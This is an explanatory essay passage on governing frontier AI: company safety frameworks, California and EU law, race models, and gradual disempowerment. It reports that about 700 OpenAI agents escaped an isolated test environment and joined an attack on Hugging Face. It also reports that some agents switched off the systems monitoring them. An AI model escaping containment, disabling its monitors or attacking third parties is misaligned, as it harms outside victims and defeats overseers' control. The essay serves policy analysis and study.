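At the same time, Anthropic made another promise that may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

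Amodei wants a law that would impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is less than a quarter as long. Caution about a new rule may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably reflects the disadvantage of waiting while rivals don't.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that such steps will lead others to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell its rivals, which then take more interest in that practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company that stays ahead to set an example also pushes its competitors to build more powerful AI faster.

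Anthropic's delay is fairly good evidence that a company can slow down under competition, but much weaker evidence that a declared limit can make it do so, because Anthropic itself chose the standard and the length of the delay, and told the public only after it had decided.

### Laws that hold companies to their frameworks

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers the companies' voluntary commitments the most weakly designed, although they govern the most capable systems. Lawmakers have started to give some of these commitments legal force.

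A California law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every large developer of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but Congress could override both laws.

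The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose the greatest risks. Companies can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025 or by showing in some other way that they comply. Under the code, a company must have a framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework must cover four dangers, including loss of human control, and define levels of risk by what a model can do. At least one level must be higher than any existing model has reached, and the company must estimate when its models might exceed the highest one.

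That last requirement makes companies declare some of their lines before they are close to crossing them, when it is easier to set an honest line. California's law relies more on what each company chooses to write. A developer that promises to pause can be penalized for carrying on, but one that promises only to publish a report only has to publish it. In the Singapore experiment, fines made players keep their pledges more often but also made them pledge less, and this law could have the same effect.

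Anthropic already separates its legal duties from its broader ambitions. It complies with California's SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and says its main safety policy isn't designed to cover every legal obligation. It dropped the promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It didn't cite the law as a reason, and competition is enough to explain the decision, but the law would have given a company in its position another reason to be careful about what it promised.

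### California sues OpenAI

California has also gone to court under older laws that don't depend on a safety framework. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During a security test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took part in the attack after escaping from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

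Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive and therefore broke California's law against unfair competition. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The complaint also alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, a danger to the community that a judge can order the company to remove. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

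OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. Each entity would owe about $130,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if the judge counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents, and $2.5 billion if the judge counted a million misled users. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, which could cost far more than the smaller penalty.

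The deception claim resembles the French ruling against TotalEnergies' advertising, and a developer can protect itself from such a claim by saying less about safety. It may also become more reluctant to publish embarrassing findings, since Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that some of its agents had switched off the systems monitoring them. Keeping quiet doesn't protect a developer from the nuisance claim, which concerns the danger itself rather than what the company said about it.

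## Whether a declared limit on the loss of human control would bind

The limits AI companies have set mostly concern what a single model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon. But people could also lose control while every model does what its owner asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and governments as AI takes over the work these systems have needed people to do. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power.

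### How people could lose influence

Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate and listen to them, while one funded by oil exports needs them less and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, other governments could end up in a similar position.

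Competition makes it hard to resist handing decisions to AI. A company whose managers check every investment decides more slowly than a rival that leaves the decision to AI, and it may lose business. A government that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't. The company or government that hands over a decision gets the benefit but bears only part of the loss of human influence.

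Suppose ending human review saves a company $10 million a year but does $50 million of harm, spread evenly over a country of 50 million people. If the company has 1,000 shareholders, together they bear $1,000 of that harm. The company has the same incentive to free-ride that governments have with carbon dioxide.

Unlike warming, the loss of human control could weaken people's ability to stop it. Companies that profit from AI could spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes on AI would have less reason to care what voters want. Fossil fuel companies also lobby, but warming doesn't make a government less dependent on its citizens.

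This forecast is based on economic reasoning and historical comparisons, and it may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes it and a similar scenario for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. If the resulting disruption cut off investment in AI, the process might stall.

### A cap on unreviewed decisions

A limit has to be set on something measurable. One measure Kulveit and colleagues suggest is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They propose no threshold and have no measurements, so the figures in this example are invented.

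Suppose a country's banks decide on 10,000 large business loans a year. AI decides 9,000 alone, and people review the other 1,000. The government then declares that AI may decide no more than 60% without human review, so the banks have to review 4,000. At €500 each, the extra 3,000 reviews cost €1.5 million a year, and some customers may leave for a faster foreign lender. The cap has bound the banks if they comply anyway.

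But an employee who approves the AI's recommendation after thirty seconds also counts as having reviewed the loan. If only a quarter of the 4,000 reviews are genuine, AI still in effect decides 90% of the loans, just as it did before the cap. A regulator could slip in applications with deliberate errors and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Both checks would make reviews slower and more expensive, which gives banks more reason to avoid them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem with any limit on AI, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices.

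### What a line could achieve

One clear advantage of a cap like this over a temperature goal is that nobody has to divide it up. Governments that agreed on 2°C never settled how much each country could emit, and Dutch appeal judges couldn't work out what percentage Shell should cut its emissions by. The same 60% cap would apply to every bank, so a judge, a voter or an investor could tell which banks were over it. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, a common minimum also worked much better than individual pledges.

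The cap would also make banks keep records of who decided what. Those records would be useful even if 60% turned out to be the wrong number.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, argues that the 2°C and 1.5°C goals focused attention and gave advocates a standard to hold governments to. It also suggests that AI may be easier to govern than emissions, because only a handful of leading developers and one or two dozen states matter, while there are billions of emitters.

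That is a good argument for limits on building powerful models, but a weaker one for limits on gradual disempowerment. A great many banks, hospitals and ministries use AI, and each decides how much to delegate to it. Developers could build the limit into their products, for example by making a model wait for a reviewer's approval, but customers might then switch to a model without the limit.

### Nobody knows where the line is

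Nothing obvious would happen if the banks' share rose from 60% to 61%. Thomä and Caldecott (2026) faced the same problem on a larger scale in *Silicon Boundaries*, a report from the University of Oxford and the research group Theia Finance Labs. They borrowed the idea of planetary boundaries, the environmental limits beyond which damage may become irreversible. They define a silicon boundary as the point at which AI and related technologies contribute so much to social instability that the harm outweighs their benefits.

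The report names more than thirty boundaries in nine categories, including the "loss of meaningful human agency in consequential decisions", but doesn't set a threshold for any of them. A diagram comparing carbon with silicon shows 1.5°C for climate and question marks for AI.

More research may not produce a fixed number either. According to the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's web page for *Silicon Boundaries*, the thresholds depend on safeguards, how people use the technology and how society responds, and they differ between societies. Stronger institutions and better training let a society absorb more AI safely. So a bank whose staff can spot and reverse a bad loan might safely delegate more to AI than a bank without such staff.

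Governments can measure the temperature, but companies could dispute both where a limit on the loss of human control lies and whether they had crossed it. The page's line about climate, "The physics does not negotiate," overstates this difference, because the 2°C limit began as a judgment about tolerable risk and governments negotiated it.

A movable limit usefully lets governments strengthen institutions as well as restrict AI, but it also gives every company near the limit an argument for raising it. Anthropic has already revised its own limits several times, sometimes for sensible reasons. In Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, players who didn't know where the danger began set a target and then ignored it.

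The campaigner's essay also warns about false precision. Many people came to treat 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that the fight wasn't over. A declared limit on AI could lose credibility in the same way if companies crossed it and nothing visibly went wrong.

It may also be harder to make the case for restraint with AI than with fossil fuels. As the essay points out, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, as some people do about AI. A hospital that delegates more decisions to AI may treat more patients this year, while any loss of human influence would build up slowly.

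### Why a race is harder to stop than free-riding

A country that free-rides on others' emissions cuts saves money, but it mostly leaves the others no worse off than if no country had cut emissions. In an AI race, whoever goes ahead also takes something from those who hold back, such as customers or military advantage.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

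Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing to one another. If no team knows anyone's ability and all have chosen the same *s*, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε can expect

gain = ε × *s* × *e* ÷ μ

loss = ε ÷ *n*

The gain is the extra chance of winning (ε ÷ μ) times the value of winning rather than having a rival win (*s* × *e*). The loss is the extra chance of disaster times the team's chance of winning. The teams settle on the safety level where the two are equal, *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or on complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

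If two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 are both completely safe, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.005, so it cuts corners. Once both have lowered their safety to 0.5, the gain has also fallen to 0.005 and further cuts bring no net benefit. Teams would therefore be most tempted to break an agreement on complete safety when everyone was keeping it, because the race would then probably end in a working AI that each team wants to own.

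The table gives the chance of disaster with μ = 1.

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

In the model, a team that becomes more careful on its own falls behind, so the others can win while taking less risk. One team's caution therefore doesn't necessarily make its rivals reckless. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three developers slows slightly, the other two also slow if the winner's prize is more than three times what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses, and they speed up if the prize is smaller.

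Gan also separates free-riding from racing by calculating how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, before a developer accepted it. If one rule slowed all three developers together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. A developer deciding alone would require 0.0075, because it counts only a third of the danger it adds. The chance to beat its rivals raises the figure further, to 0.083.

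The last figure is illustrative. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, then chose the strength of the competition to fit those assumptions. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the figure falls from 0.083 to 0.017, and free-riding accounts for a much larger share of it.

In Gan's model, if one of the three developers almost stops its research, the other two reduce the share of their computing power that they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The same restriction on all three would reduce it to 6%.

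Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. At intermediate risk, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The model doesn't include a declared limit, but one might help in this intermediate range by giving both firms a reason to expect restraint.

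In this model, restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react later, so openness shows them how close their rivals are but doesn't help them enforce a bargain. Real developers can react, which makes the case for openness stronger.

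In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a catastrophe would wipe out the developers' own profits. Gradual disempowerment might leave companies profitable for years, so self-interest would restrain them less.

Some researchers doubt that racing is in anyone's interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races increases its own risks, probably overestimates the benefits and makes its opponents more likely to race. If leaders agreed, a declared limit would need little enforcement. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid lagging behind a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in two-player contests were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were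 behind. Whoever is losing may therefore be the first to abandon a declared limit.

### What the climate routes would need

Where climate targets had an effect, it came through national law, courts, money, cheaper technology and, in the ozone treaty, trade restrictions. To work for AI, each of these would need something that AI policy mostly lacks.

Britain can enforce carbon budgets only because officials can count emissions and an independent committee checks the government's progress. A law limiting the loss of human control would need companies to record whether a person or an AI made each important decision, and inspectors who could test whether people really reviewed the AI's decisions. The EU's code for AI developers covers loss of control as a risk from models, but it doesn't limit how many decisions a company such as a bank delegates to AI. A tax might be easier to run than a cap.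 Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI and using some of the money to subsidize human participation. Such a tax would discourage delegation, as a carbon price discourages emissions, without anyone having to know exactly where the danger begins.

The judges who ordered the Netherlands to cut emissions by 25% relied on a scientific estimate that the government had accepted. For a court to enforce a limit on AI in the same way, a respected scientific body would have to estimate how much delegation is dangerous, and governments would have to endorse the figure. Claimants would also have to show harm. A business that was refused a loan because no person read its application could probably show it, but a citizen who had lost a little influence over the economy would find it much harder.

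Thomä and Caldecott warn investors that data centres could lose value if governments restrict AI, as coal mines could under a strict carbon limit. They cite a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion in data centre spending from 2025 to 2028. Investors could calculate that a 2°C limit left room for 565 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050, far less than burning the world's fossil fuel reserves would release. Nobody can make a similar calculation for computing power, because its effects depend on what people use it for. To act on an AI limit, investors would need a threshold, reports from companies on what they delegate to AI, and a reason to expect enforcement. Banks' climate pledges had no measurable effect on their lending, so investors would probably wait for a law on AI before acting.

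Solar panels became so cheap that even companies that didn't care about the climate bought them. Human review, by contrast, will probably become more expensive relative to AI as AI gets faster. A tool that lets one person supervise many more decisions well would be the nearest equivalent to the solar panel, and governments could subsidize early versions as Germany subsidized solar power. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. But if a reviewer needs one AI to explain what another has done, it is unclear how much control the reviewer still has.

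To enforce a limit on AI through trade penalties, the countries that adopted it would have to withhold something outsiders need, perhaps access to their markets or to advanced chips. They would also have to detect violations, which would be harder than testing a refrigerator for banned chemicals, because nothing in an imported car shows whether people reviewed the decisions behind it. And they would need the leading AI powers as members. Kulveit and colleagues warn that otherwise the most powerful economies could be the ones whose people have the least influence. The United States looks unlikely to join. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

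### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached one.

The Global Call has mostly been followed by more appeals. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if governments met that deadline, the framework could come almost eleven months after the date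 set in the Global Call.

The American government chose a voluntary approach. In September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

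Some officials want binding rules on one kind of decision, whether a weapon may attack without human approval. In September, ministers and UN officials urged governments to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at an arms-control conference in November, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).
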